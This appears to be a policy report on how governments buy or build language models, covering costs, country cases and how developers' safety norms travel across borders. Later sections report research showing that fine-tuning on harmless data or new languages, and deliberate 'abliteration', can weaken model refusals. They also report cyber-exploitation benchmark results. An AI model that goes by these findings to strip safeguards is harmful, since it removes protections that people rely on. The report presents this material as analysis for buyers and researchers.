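*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers governments a framework for this decision that orders the options by how much control each one gives. A government that pays for each request to a provider's API needs almost no equipment but controls very little. Training a model from raw data gives it control over almost everything, but takes far more money and skill. Private copies of commercial models, joint ventures and adapted open-weight models fall in between. The framework also compares the options on sovereignty, security, cost, economic development, available talent and hardware, fit with local language and law, and how fast prices and abilities are changing.

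Lu and colleagues count adapting a foreign open-weight model as building, because the government controls the adapted copy. That makes sense if the government is worried about losing access, but less so if it is worried about hidden behaviour, since the copy may keep whatever the foreign developer trained into it.

Several of the people who wrote the framework led national model projects in Singapore and Switzerland, which gives them a reason to present building a national model as worthwhile. However, they recommend no single option and report that neither country requires its agencies to use the national model.

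| Option | Concerns it reduces | Concerns it leaves | Main cost | Capability given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from a trusted state | Hidden behaviour and foreign influence, if the trust is justified | Leaked data, withdrawn access | Fees that rise with use | None, unless the foreign state withholds the best models |
| Foreign open weights at home | Leaked data, withdrawn access | Hidden behaviour, foreign influence over content | Servers and staff | Some months behind the frontier |
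| Domestic model | All four, but only partly if it starts from foreign weights | Foreign chips, mistakes by less experienced developers | Training, servers and staff, again for each new version | Usually a lot |
| Several models | Withdrawn access | The data and behaviour risks of every model in use | Extra contracts, testing and staff | Little, until the agency has to use a weaker fallback |

### What the options cost

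Woodward and Rogoyski estimate what a state without a frontier developer would pay for the kinds of control it can realistically get. Their figures are rough orders of magnitude based on other people's research.

| What the government pays for | Indicative cost | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic infrastructure that runs open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign model |
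| Control over data, and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| An open-weight model adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect of local needs by global companies |
| People who can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use a model |

Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single large training run at the frontier to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and a cluster of 100,000 accelerators already costs three to five billion. They conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to an independent frontier model.

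Adapting a model is much cheaper than training one of the same size. According to figures collected by Lu and colleagues, Singapore's team used about 76,000 accelerator-hours to adapt a Llama model with 70 billion weights to Southeast Asian languages. Switzerland's Apertus, also with 70 billion weights, took about 6 million accelerator-hours to train from scratch, roughly 80 times as many. At $2 an hour, the rate behind DeepSeek's published training cost, the computing would cost about $150,000 for the Singaporean model and $12 million for the Swiss one, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final training run, which would put Apertus's computing cost at $14 million to $48 million.

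A government can also wait for training costs to fall. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so matching a model that cost $50 million in computing to train would cost a little over $2 million three years later. By then, though, frontier models will be more capable, and so will attackers who use them.

Hosted access costs little at first, but the bill grows with use. Suppose a provider charges $4 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a government could run its own servers for $2 million a year. The two options would cost the same at 500 billion tokens a year, or 250 million requests of 2,000 tokens each. Few agencies send that many requests, so on price alone, most would do better with hosted access unless they could share the servers with other agencies.

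### Britain: American models, British computers

Britain mostly buys hosted access from American companies. It signed non-binding memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 of its staff to use ChatGPT, and OpenAI began letting British customers store their data in Britain.

The two governments also signed a Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes it as an informal memorandum covering joint research, common standards and the export of American data centres and AI models. American companies pledged £31 billion of investment alongside it. Talks broke down and restarted in February 2026, but by October the two sides were still stuck on Britain's digital services tax and its online safety rules. A ministry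 that relies on such a deal for access to American models is therefore exposed to disputes unrelated to AI.

Britain is trying to reduce this exposure by building up its own computing power. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* announced a £1.1 billion hardware plan in June 2026, with £750 million for a new national supercomputer. That sum includes £400 million for AI chips, with £150 million reserved for new designs from start-ups and British firms. Technology secretary Liz Kendall argued in a speech to London Tech Week that Britain needs more control because five companies hold 70 percent of the world's AI computing power.

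Ministers launched the spending plan a few days before the June cut-off, but the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* presented the cut-off as the whole case for such spending. The university stands to gain from the paper's argument because it hosts Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer, which has been running since 2025 on more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. The new supercomputer is still only planned.

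Some of the money for British AI also comes from the companies Britain depends on. In October 2026, Nvidia announced a $250 million investment in British AI safety research. *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the investment could deepen Britain's reliance on American technology. The same month, the government announced a biosecurity laboratory with £100 million of public money, up to £200 million in technology credits, and support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *UK announces £600 million for AI and biosecurity* (Radar Digital, 2026). Companies usually restrict such credits to their own services, so researchers who accept them will tend to build their work around American models.

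Britain is also starting to try open-weight models. On 2 December 2026 it awarded the British company Doubleword £2 million to give the government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure over 18 months, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The best open-weight models are Chinese, so officials will have to decide whether to use Chinese models or settle for weaker ones.

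### The United Arab Emirates: access with conditions

The United Arab Emirates made a more explicit bargain with the United States. In May 2025 the two governments announced an AI partnership that included a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones, to prevent the diversion of American technology, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. Woodward and Rogoyski, relying on think-tank reports, say the Emirates also had to accept American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

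Part of the Emirates' programme is already in use. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed projects worldwide in its Sovereign AI Index. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists an Abu Dhabi government cloud, which the American company Oracle operates inside the emirate on more than 4,000 Nvidia accelerators. CNAS gives its budget as $3.54 billion, or more than $800,000 per accelerator. That is many times the price of the chip, so the budget probably covers much more than this hardware.

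The cloud stores government data in Abu Dhabi, but Oracle is still subject to American law. The arrangement makes sense for a government that worries more about getting enough chips than about American warrants.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates among five countries with a government-backed project that uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, despite the limits on the country's cooperation with China. The Emirates also funds its own open-weight model family, Falcon. It has therefore tried both foreign and domestic models, though its bargain with Washington gets most of the attention.

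### Singapore: Chinese weights in a national model

Singapore's government funds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages that global companies serve poorly, such as Khmer, Burmese and Lao. SEA-LION's history shows how quickly the best option can change.

The team trained the first version from scratch in 2023, both to learn how and because the licence of Meta's original Llama model ruled out commercial use. By the second version, better open models had appeared under looser licences, so the team adapted those instead of competing with them. Its models grew to 70 billion weights, but it later dropped to 27 billion because users in the region found large models too expensive to run.

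In November 2025 the SEA-LION programme released a version built on Qwen. The team trained it further on regional languages, but as with Composer 2, that training may not change what the base model learned about other subjects. Singapore limits the damage from any flaws inherited from Qwen by not requiring agencies to use SEA-LION and letting them choose commercial models for ordinary work.

According to CNAS, the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support for Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, which is reportedly built on a proprietary Chinese model. If so, Kazakhstan may need 01.AI's help with the next version too, while Singapore can switch to another company's open weights at any time.

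### A local model against a commercial chatbot

A government that runs its own model usually gives up some capability, but the loss can be very small for simple work. Portugal's official website has a chatbot, supplied by a global technology company, that answers questions about more than 2,300 public services. For *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026), Branco, Gomes and colleagues built a competing chatbot that runs on local machines. Its model, Gervásio, is a version of Meta's Llama with extra training in Portuguese.

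Both chatbots look up relevant government pages and pass them to the model along with the question. The researchers wrote 146 direct questions and a wordier version of each. They had another AI model score each answer from 0 to 5 on how closely it matched a reference answer. They also tested whether the chatbots refused 61 improper requests.

| System | Direct questions | Wordier questions | Improper requests turned down |
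|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with page lookup | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| Official chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 | 92% |
| Gervásio 8B with page lookup | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |

The local system matched the commercial one, within the accuracy of a test this size. But the scoring model was Llama 3.3 70B, which the larger Gervásio derives from, and it may give higher scores to answers phrased like its own.

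Looking up pages helped much more than training in Portuguese, adding 0.61 points on direct questions compared with 0.24. The researchers did not test plain Llama with the lookup, so a government can't tell from these results whether it needs a national model for this job or only a good search system.

The system ran on ten Nvidia accelerators. With 100 people using it at once, 95 percent of short answers arrived within 30 seconds. With 500 people, the same share took up to 89 seconds, which is too slow for a busy public service, though more machines would fix it. The result is good evidence for chatbots that explain how to renew a passport, but it is little evidence about work such as finding flaws in software, where the strongest models are much better.

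### South Korea, France and India: paying for a domestic model

South Korea's science ministry funds a competition among groups of companies to build national models from scratch. In December 2025, SK Telecom's group released A.X K1, an open-weight model with 519 billion parameters. CNAS reports that training took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia accelerators. That is 1.8 to 2.7 million accelerator-hours, which would cost about $4 million to $5 million at $2 per accelerator-hour.

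In January 2026 the ministry dropped a team led by Naver, the country's biggest search company, after deciding that its model was not built "from scratch". The component that processed images, which was small compared with the rest of the model, used weights from Qwen. This strictness makes sense if the aim is to learn how to build every part of a model, but a downloaded component does little harm if the aim is to protect data or keep access.

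France chose a domestic company, Mistral, for its most sensitive work. In December 2025 its armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement that lets the armed forces, the ministry's other departments and several public research bodies use Mistral's models and services on infrastructure under French control. A framework agreement sets the terms for the ministry's purchases, so it does not show how many soldiers or officials use the models.

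A month earlier, France and Germany had announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to supply AI to public administrations. Lu and colleagues say the system would run in European data centres under a board of European nationals. France accepts a less capable model in exchange for this control, since the top-ranked models are all American or Chinese.

India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. Singh and Sengupta put the budget of its national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, at about $1.14 billion. Two of the resulting model families, Sarvam and Param2, appeared at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Indian health and education services already use Sarvam's models, which cover many of the country's languages.

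Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture, warn that India could pay for computers and models without gaining lasting control over them. They express part of the argument as a formula for a country's control over its models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

M = 1 − e<sup>−ax</sup> + θDC, up to a maximum of 1

Here x is spending on models, a is how productive that spending is, D and C are the country's capacity in data and computing, and θ is how much the two reinforce each other. D and C are multiplied, so weakness in one reduces the benefit of strength in the other. With θ at 0.5, a country that scores 0.8 on both gains 0.32, while a country with the same data but only 0.2 in computing gains 0.08. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula clarifies the argument without testing it. The paper's more practical point is that India has no coordinated plan for updating and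 correcting models after release, and that a model without updates soon becomes a poor substitute for a foreign one.

### China: registration keeps foreign models out

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the authorities can have it blocked.

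China's rules don't ban foreign models by name. But under technical guidance from February 2024, companies building on someone else's model were supposed to choose a registered one, which made it hard to build a public product even on a downloaded American model. The guidance also required a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of those it should. Foreign developers could train a model to pass only by adopting China's political limits.

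Foreign companies have mostly worked with registered Chinese providers instead. In 2025, Alibaba's chairman said Apple had chosen his company's AI for iPhones sold in China. Foreign models would be scarce in China even without the registration requirement, because American developers also restrict access. OpenAI blocked API access from China in 2024, and Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies anywhere.

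Chinese officials use domestic models in their work. In February 2025, for example, a district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek to process documents and sort requests from the public. China gives up much less capability by using domestic models than most countries would, because its best models are only months behind the American ones.

### Trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT among Chinese users

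Some people in China use ChatGPT anyway, through virtual private networks that hide their location. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports a survey of 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a domestic and a foreign AI product. Participants rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT from 1 to 5 on two kinds of trust: belief that the system is competent and reliable, and emotional trust, such as willingness to share worries with it. They also rated their trust in the government.

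| Average rating | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, all users | 3.58 | 3.50 |
| Emotional trust, all users | 3.44 | 3.18 |
| Competence, low trust in government | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Competence, high trust in government | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Emotional trust, low trust in government | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Emotional trust, high trust in government | 3.68 | 3.25 |

DeepSeek's lead on competence was only about an eighth of a standard deviation, and its lead on emotional trust was about three times as large. Both leads came mainly from people who trusted the government. People who didn't rated the two systems almost the same.

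The survey cannot isolate the effect of nationality, because DeepSeek and ChatGPT also differ in price, proficiency in Chinese and accessibility in China. It ran from February to April 2025, when DeepSeek's sudden success was national news. The participants were mostly young, and the survey excluded people who would never bypass the restrictions to use ChatGPT. Some participants may also have answered cautiously when asked whether they trusted the Party.

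Even so, the pattern should matter to a government that hopes to win citizens over with a national model, because people who distrust the state may trust its chatbot no more than a foreign one. A national model also has to compete with products people already know. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held 88 percent of the market for business API access to models.

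### Spreading the work over several models

The British armed forces are paying to avoid depending on any one model. On the same day as the Doubleword contract, the Cabinet Office announced a £3.1 million contract with the British company Arondite for software that will let the forces replace one supplier's model with another's without rebuilding the systems around it. The navy and some army units already use Arondite's platform, but the company still has to develop the new software.

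Switching models only helps if they are not all cut off at once. Suppose an agency uses two American models, and each has a 10 percent chance of being cut off in a given year. If the causes were unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 1 percent. But if 8 of the 10 percentage points came from government orders that applied to every American provider, the chance of losing both would be just over 8 percent. Replacing one of the two with a downloaded model would help far more than adding a third American supplier.

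Every extra model also needs its own security checks, and its provider may see some of the agency's data. An agency can limit that exposure by sending sensitive documents only to a model on its own machines and using hosted models for public information. It then relies on its staff or software to sort the requests correctly.

### What a domestic model still depends on

CNAS's index suggests that few governments have ended their dependence on foreign technology, although they often present domestic models as a way to do so. By June 2026, the index covered 184 projects in 67 countries, excluding the United States and China. About 63 percent of the infrastructure and model projects disclosed a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or half of all infrastructure and model projects, involved an American company. Nvidia supplied accelerators to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects, and probably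 to more, since some do not disclose their chips.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent after CNAS published the index in April. This figure overstates the projects' independence from foreign suppliers. CNAS's entry for South Korea's A.X K1 lists only Korean partners, even though the model was trained on Nvidia chips.

Investment is also concentrated. The United States and China hold 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and outside those two countries, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment that CNAS tracks. These totals include both early announcements and money that governments have already spent, so they are a poor guide to what exists. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* also finds that many national efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise.

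Many national models also start from foreign weights. Of the 25 model projects that disclose a base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. About 40 percent of all model projects now train from scratch, a record share. But two-thirds of the models trained this way have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

A domestic provider can also have foreign investors. When the French company Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, ASML, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, invested the most, and Nvidia and several American funds also took part. The French state can screen a takeover of Mistral, but it cannot force investors to fund the company's next model.

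Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, argue that technology companies now sell "sovereignty" as a product and get to define it in their own favour. They compare this with the twentieth-century concessions under which American and British oil companies controlled production in Middle Eastern countries that were formally sovereign, and they urge governments to measure how much technology suppliers actually hand over. The comparison has limits, as they acknowledge, because the oil companies were buying a resource and the AI companies are selling one. This puts governments that buy AI in a weaker position in one respect. Oil producers eventually nationalised their fields and kept pumping, whereas a government that seized an American company's data centre would get the chips inside it but no replacements.

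CNAS concludes, correctly, that national data centres merely move a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another, but it leaves out how quickly losing each layer can cause harm. A hosted model can disappear within hours, as in June, while a country that loses access to new base weights falls behind over months. A country that can no longer buy chips can usually keep using the ones it has for several years, although it will struggle to add capacity. A domestic model therefore gives a government time to find another supplier, provided the government also has the machines to run the model and people who can maintain it.

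How much that time is worth depends on the task. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. Apertus is far behind the frontier, but Ticino's translators do not need a frontier model. Although Switzerland trained Apertus on Nvidia chips, no foreign government can switch it off.

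## How a developer's safety norms cross borders

A developer's safety norms are its rules on what its model will refuse, how customers may use it, and how the company tests and monitors it. A government that picks a provider by nationality also picks a set of safety norms, often without having compared them. When Ticino chose Apertus for its translations, it got the rules that the Swiss developers had trained into the model. A ministry that uses Claude or Kimi K3 gets rules set by a company in San Francisco or Beijing.

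### Five channels

A developer's norms can reach people in another country in five ways:

- Trained behaviour, such as a model's refusal to help plan a bombing.
- Usage terms, meaning the contract or licence that sets out what customers may do.
- Monitoring of hosted use, which lets a provider notice abuse and close an account.
- Testing shared with foreign institutes, whose findings the developer can use to improve the model for everyone.
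- Imitation, when rivals or regulators copy a developer's rules.

A developer that monitors how its model is used can restrict even a foreign government's use of it. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with suspected links to Chinese government bodies after their users asked ChatGPT for help with plans to monitor social media. OpenAI would not have seen those requests if the users had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

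What a government receives through the first four channels depends on how it gets the model.

| Channel | Hosted service | Unmodified weights on its own servers | Weights it has fine-tuned | Version made to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Yes, plus the provider's filters | Yes, usually without the filters | Often weaker | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Usage terms | Provider can enforce them | Mostly on paper | Mostly on paper | Negotiable |
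| Monitoring | By the provider | Only by the government itself | Only by the government itself | Depends on the host |
| Shared testing | Relevant until the provider changes the service | Relevant to that exact copy | Needs repeating | Needs repeating |

Others can copy a developer's safety norms without buying its models. In January 2026, Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, a long statement of Claude's intended values and behaviour, and gave up its copyright so that anyone could reuse the text. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, notes that OpenAI's latest rules for its models echo Anthropic's approach.

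Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from an American non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

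### The case for spreading norms through adoption

OpenAI launched a programme called OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 to help governments build on what it calls "democratic AI". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that the programme also fitted the Trump administration's goal of beating China in AI, and that people disagree about what democratic AI means. The argument for such programmes is that a country that adopts a carefully trained model also adopts the care that went into it. Four things would have to be true:

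1. The buyer receives the behaviour that the developer trained.
2. The behaviour persists when the buyer adapts the model.
3. The developer's terms bind a customer that is a state.
4. The norms suit the people who will live with them.

### What the buyer receives

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

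OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully meet the goal described in its Model Spec, so a ministry should test the behaviour of the model it is buying instead of relying on the document.

Some of a hosted model's safeguards also operate outside the model, such as the classifiers that block most cybersecurity work on Fable 5. A government that negotiated a private copy without those classifiers would get much weaker safeguards.

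Governments can also license a base model, which has learned from text but has not yet had safety training, and do the safety training themselves. Lu and colleagues list this among the options for states that want more control. A government that takes this option has to supply most of the norms. The base version of one small Llama model scored 17 percentage points lower on safety tests than the version Meta had trained to follow instructions, and 35 points lower on tests of cyber misuse.

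#### Versions made for governments

Developers may also change a model's behaviour at a government's request. Anthropic said in 2025 that its Claude Gov models, built for American national-security customers, refuse less often when working with classified material. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

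OpenAI has been working with G42 on a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. In February, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the chatbot would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. A person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped it would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is one anonymous account of what the customer wants, and OpenAI may not have agreed to it.

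On the day that report appeared, OpenAI published its rules for local versions of its models. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) states that certain red lines apply to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to enable mass surveillance, persecution or weapons of mass destruction, or let anyone use them for large-scale manipulation. It also promises that local versions will not change the substance or balance of the facts in an answer, only its language or tone, and that they will tell users what kind of information has been left out for legal reasons, and why.

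However, OpenAI makes those two promises only for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. They might not cover a chatbot that G42 or an Emirati ministry ran for officials. The red lines would still apply, but someone would have to decide whether a chatbot's slant in favour of the monarchy amounts to manipulation.

Most local versions will probably be less contentious. OpenAI's pilot in Estonia, for example, adapts ChatGPT to the national school curriculum. The buyer of an ordinary hosted service receives most of the developer's norms, so the first premise holds best where a government asks for the fewest changes.

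### What adaptation does to safeguards

A government that adapts a model to its own language or work can weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several experiments in which training on only 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. A filter for harmful training data would not catch these examples, because they are harmless. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a library of tools for repairing such damage, reports that the effect occurs across families of open-weight models. It explains that a model's safety depends on a small part of what its weights encode, and training for a new task can overwrite that part.

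Training a model in a new language can have the same effect. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of research on languages with little training data, describes an experiment in which harmless training in new or invented languages weakened a model's safeguards. This is a concern for national programmes, most of which adapt a foreign model to local languages.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) measured how safety had changed in models that people had already adapted and published. It compared eight relatives of a small Llama model with Meta's own instruction-trained version on 15 public benchmarks. The table shows some of the results in percentage points, where a negative number means the model was less safe than Meta's version.

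| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base model, before safety training | −17.5 | −34.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 |
| code-instruct, for programming | −3.1 | −2.1 |
| Abliterated, with refusals deliberately removed | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| CyberXP_Agent, for cybersecurity | −2.0 | +16.2 |
| Vikhr-Instruct, for Russian | +6.2 | +11.6 |
| Average of all eight | −4.9 | −4.8 |

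The average loss on harmful requests comes mostly from the two worst models, one of which is the base model. The other six lost about 1.3 points on average, and the Russian adaptation became safer. The model whose maker had tried to remove its refusals showed only a small loss, which is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points. A similar group of Qwen models showed no average loss on harmful requests but refused more harmless ones.

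A buyer may also be able to repair the damage with a small change to the adapted model's weights. Han and Takahashi used the original model's internal activity to find a pattern associated with safe answers, then made such a change to strengthen that pattern in the adapted models. This raised the Llama group's safety score by about 8.5 points, more than it had lost. They do not claim that the repair would survive an attacker who knew about it.

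These models have between one and two billion weights, and Kimi K3 has well over a thousand times as many. There is no comparable audit of adapted frontier models. The Portuguese chatbot test used a model a little closer to frontier size, a 70-billion-weight Llama. The adapted version refused only about three fewer of the 61 improper requests than plain Llama did.

The second premise is therefore unreliable. A government should assume that its adapted model has different safeguards from the original until it has tested both. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting access to the most capable models, likewise notes that nobody has to repeat official safety evaluations on the adapted versions people end up using. If a customer removes safeguards through a provider's own fine-tuning service, the provider can at least detect this and withdraw the adapted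 model.

### Whether terms bind a state

A provider's main way to enforce its terms against a government is to stop serving it. This works only if the provider hosts the model, learns about the violation and is willing to lose the customer. Anthropic showed it was willing to lose the Pentagon as a customer when it refused the demand for unrestricted use, but it was much less able to learn what the Pentagon was doing.

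According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced questions about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He admitted that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If Anthropic cannot find out how its own government uses its model, it would probably learn even less from a foreign army that ran a copy on a classified network.

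Terms on open weights are even weaker. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but in 2024 Reuters found that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta could do little beyond saying that the use was unauthorised.

Companies also change their terms when customers or markets change. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index*. The Emirates is both a customer of OpenAI and, through MGX, an investor in it, which would make it expensive for OpenAI to enforce a red line there. OpenAI may still enforce it, but a citizen of the Emirates has no way to check, and terms visible only to the company and the customer do little to protect a third party.

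### Whether the norms suit the public

A model trained mainly on American ideas of what is risky or polite may serve people elsewhere badly. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on questions about culture in the Middle East and North Africa. Nearly all answered less accurately in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than in English, including models that specialise in Arabic. The gap could simply reflect weaker language skills.

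The pattern of refusals is harder to explain that way. The models refused less often in the local language than in English when they had to answer as a local person, but more often in the local language when they had to answer as an outside observer. This would fit if companies did most of their safety training in English, so that the models misjudge what is sensitive in other languages.

A model developed in a country does not necessarily answer questions about that country more accurately than a foreign model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, gave ten models questions in six languages, drawn from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 88 percent of the Korean questions correctly, compared with 72 percent for HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver. GPT-4o also beat the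 Thai national model in Thai by 27 percentage points. In Chinese, however, Alibaba's Qwen2 beat GPT-4o by 85 percent to 82. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the national models were mostly much smaller than GPT-4o.

Knowing a country's culture doesn't give a foreign company the right to decide what its people may ask a chatbot. OpenAI says it considers what its staff hear from people around the world when it revises the Model Spec, but OpenAI still makes the decision. Korean voters who dislike the result can complain to the company but have no vote on who runs it.

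Letting the government decide is not always better for the public. If the Emirati chatbot turns out as the anonymous source described, it will suit the ruling family, and other residents will not have been consulted. The fourth premise therefore holds for rules against helping to make biological weapons, which almost everyone accepts, but is much less certain for rules about politics, religion or sex.

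### Chinese developers by the same measure

Chinese safety norms also reach foreign users through Chinese models. The Chinese guidance described earlier, with its quotas for what a model must refuse, became a national standard in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups, and the group on "core socialist values" includes terrorism, violence and obscenity as well as subversion and damage to the country's image. A developer that trains a model to pass the tests therefore trains it for both censorship and ordinary safety, and foreign users who download the weights get the results of both.

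China's voluntary rules cover more extreme dangers. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses the loss of human control over AI and its misuse to make biological or nuclear weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to be more open about safety.

Developers do not reliably keep their safety promises, whatever country they are based in. The Chinese company Zhipu and the French company Mistral both signed international commitments in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, which is a plan for handling severe risks. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that neither had published a full one.

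#### Comparative grades

The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts reviewed the evidence, including one based in Beijing.

| Company | Country | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | C | C |
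| Meta | United States | D+ | D− | C− |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | D− | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | C− | D− |
| xAI | United States | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F |

On the index's scale, where a C is worth 2 points and a D is worth 1, the five American-owned companies average 1.8 and the three Chinese companies 0.7. But the American-owned companies range from 2.7 for Anthropic to 0.7 for xAI, so a buyer would learn more from a company's own score than from its nationality. On current harms, the category that includes safety benchmarks, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta.

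The index mostly measures what companies disclose and promise. Companies earn credit for answering the institute's own survey, which Z.ai did and the other two Chinese companies did not, and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades owed more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own initiative. If so, the companies' nationality is some guide to their norms, because those norms come from the state.

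#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The index did not cover Moonshot, which has since set a norm that no regulation is publicly known to have required. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3, the company tried to limit the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

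Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts at each task and had to run code of its choice on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
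| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model still solves well over twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 did, so anyone who downloads it gets a much better hacking tool than Moonshot offered in July. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The company argues that the best closed models are still ahead and that open models help defenders check their own software. The benchmark is Moonshot's own, so outsiders cannot easily confirm the figures.

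A norm of removing dangerous training data could survive adaptation better than a trained refusal. Further training can quickly undo refusals, but anyone who wants a missing skill has to teach it to the model. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text related to biological weapons from a small model's training data, and the model then resisted long attempts to train the knowledge back in. But Moonshot removed data only from the later stages of training, so the missing skills may be easier to restore in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

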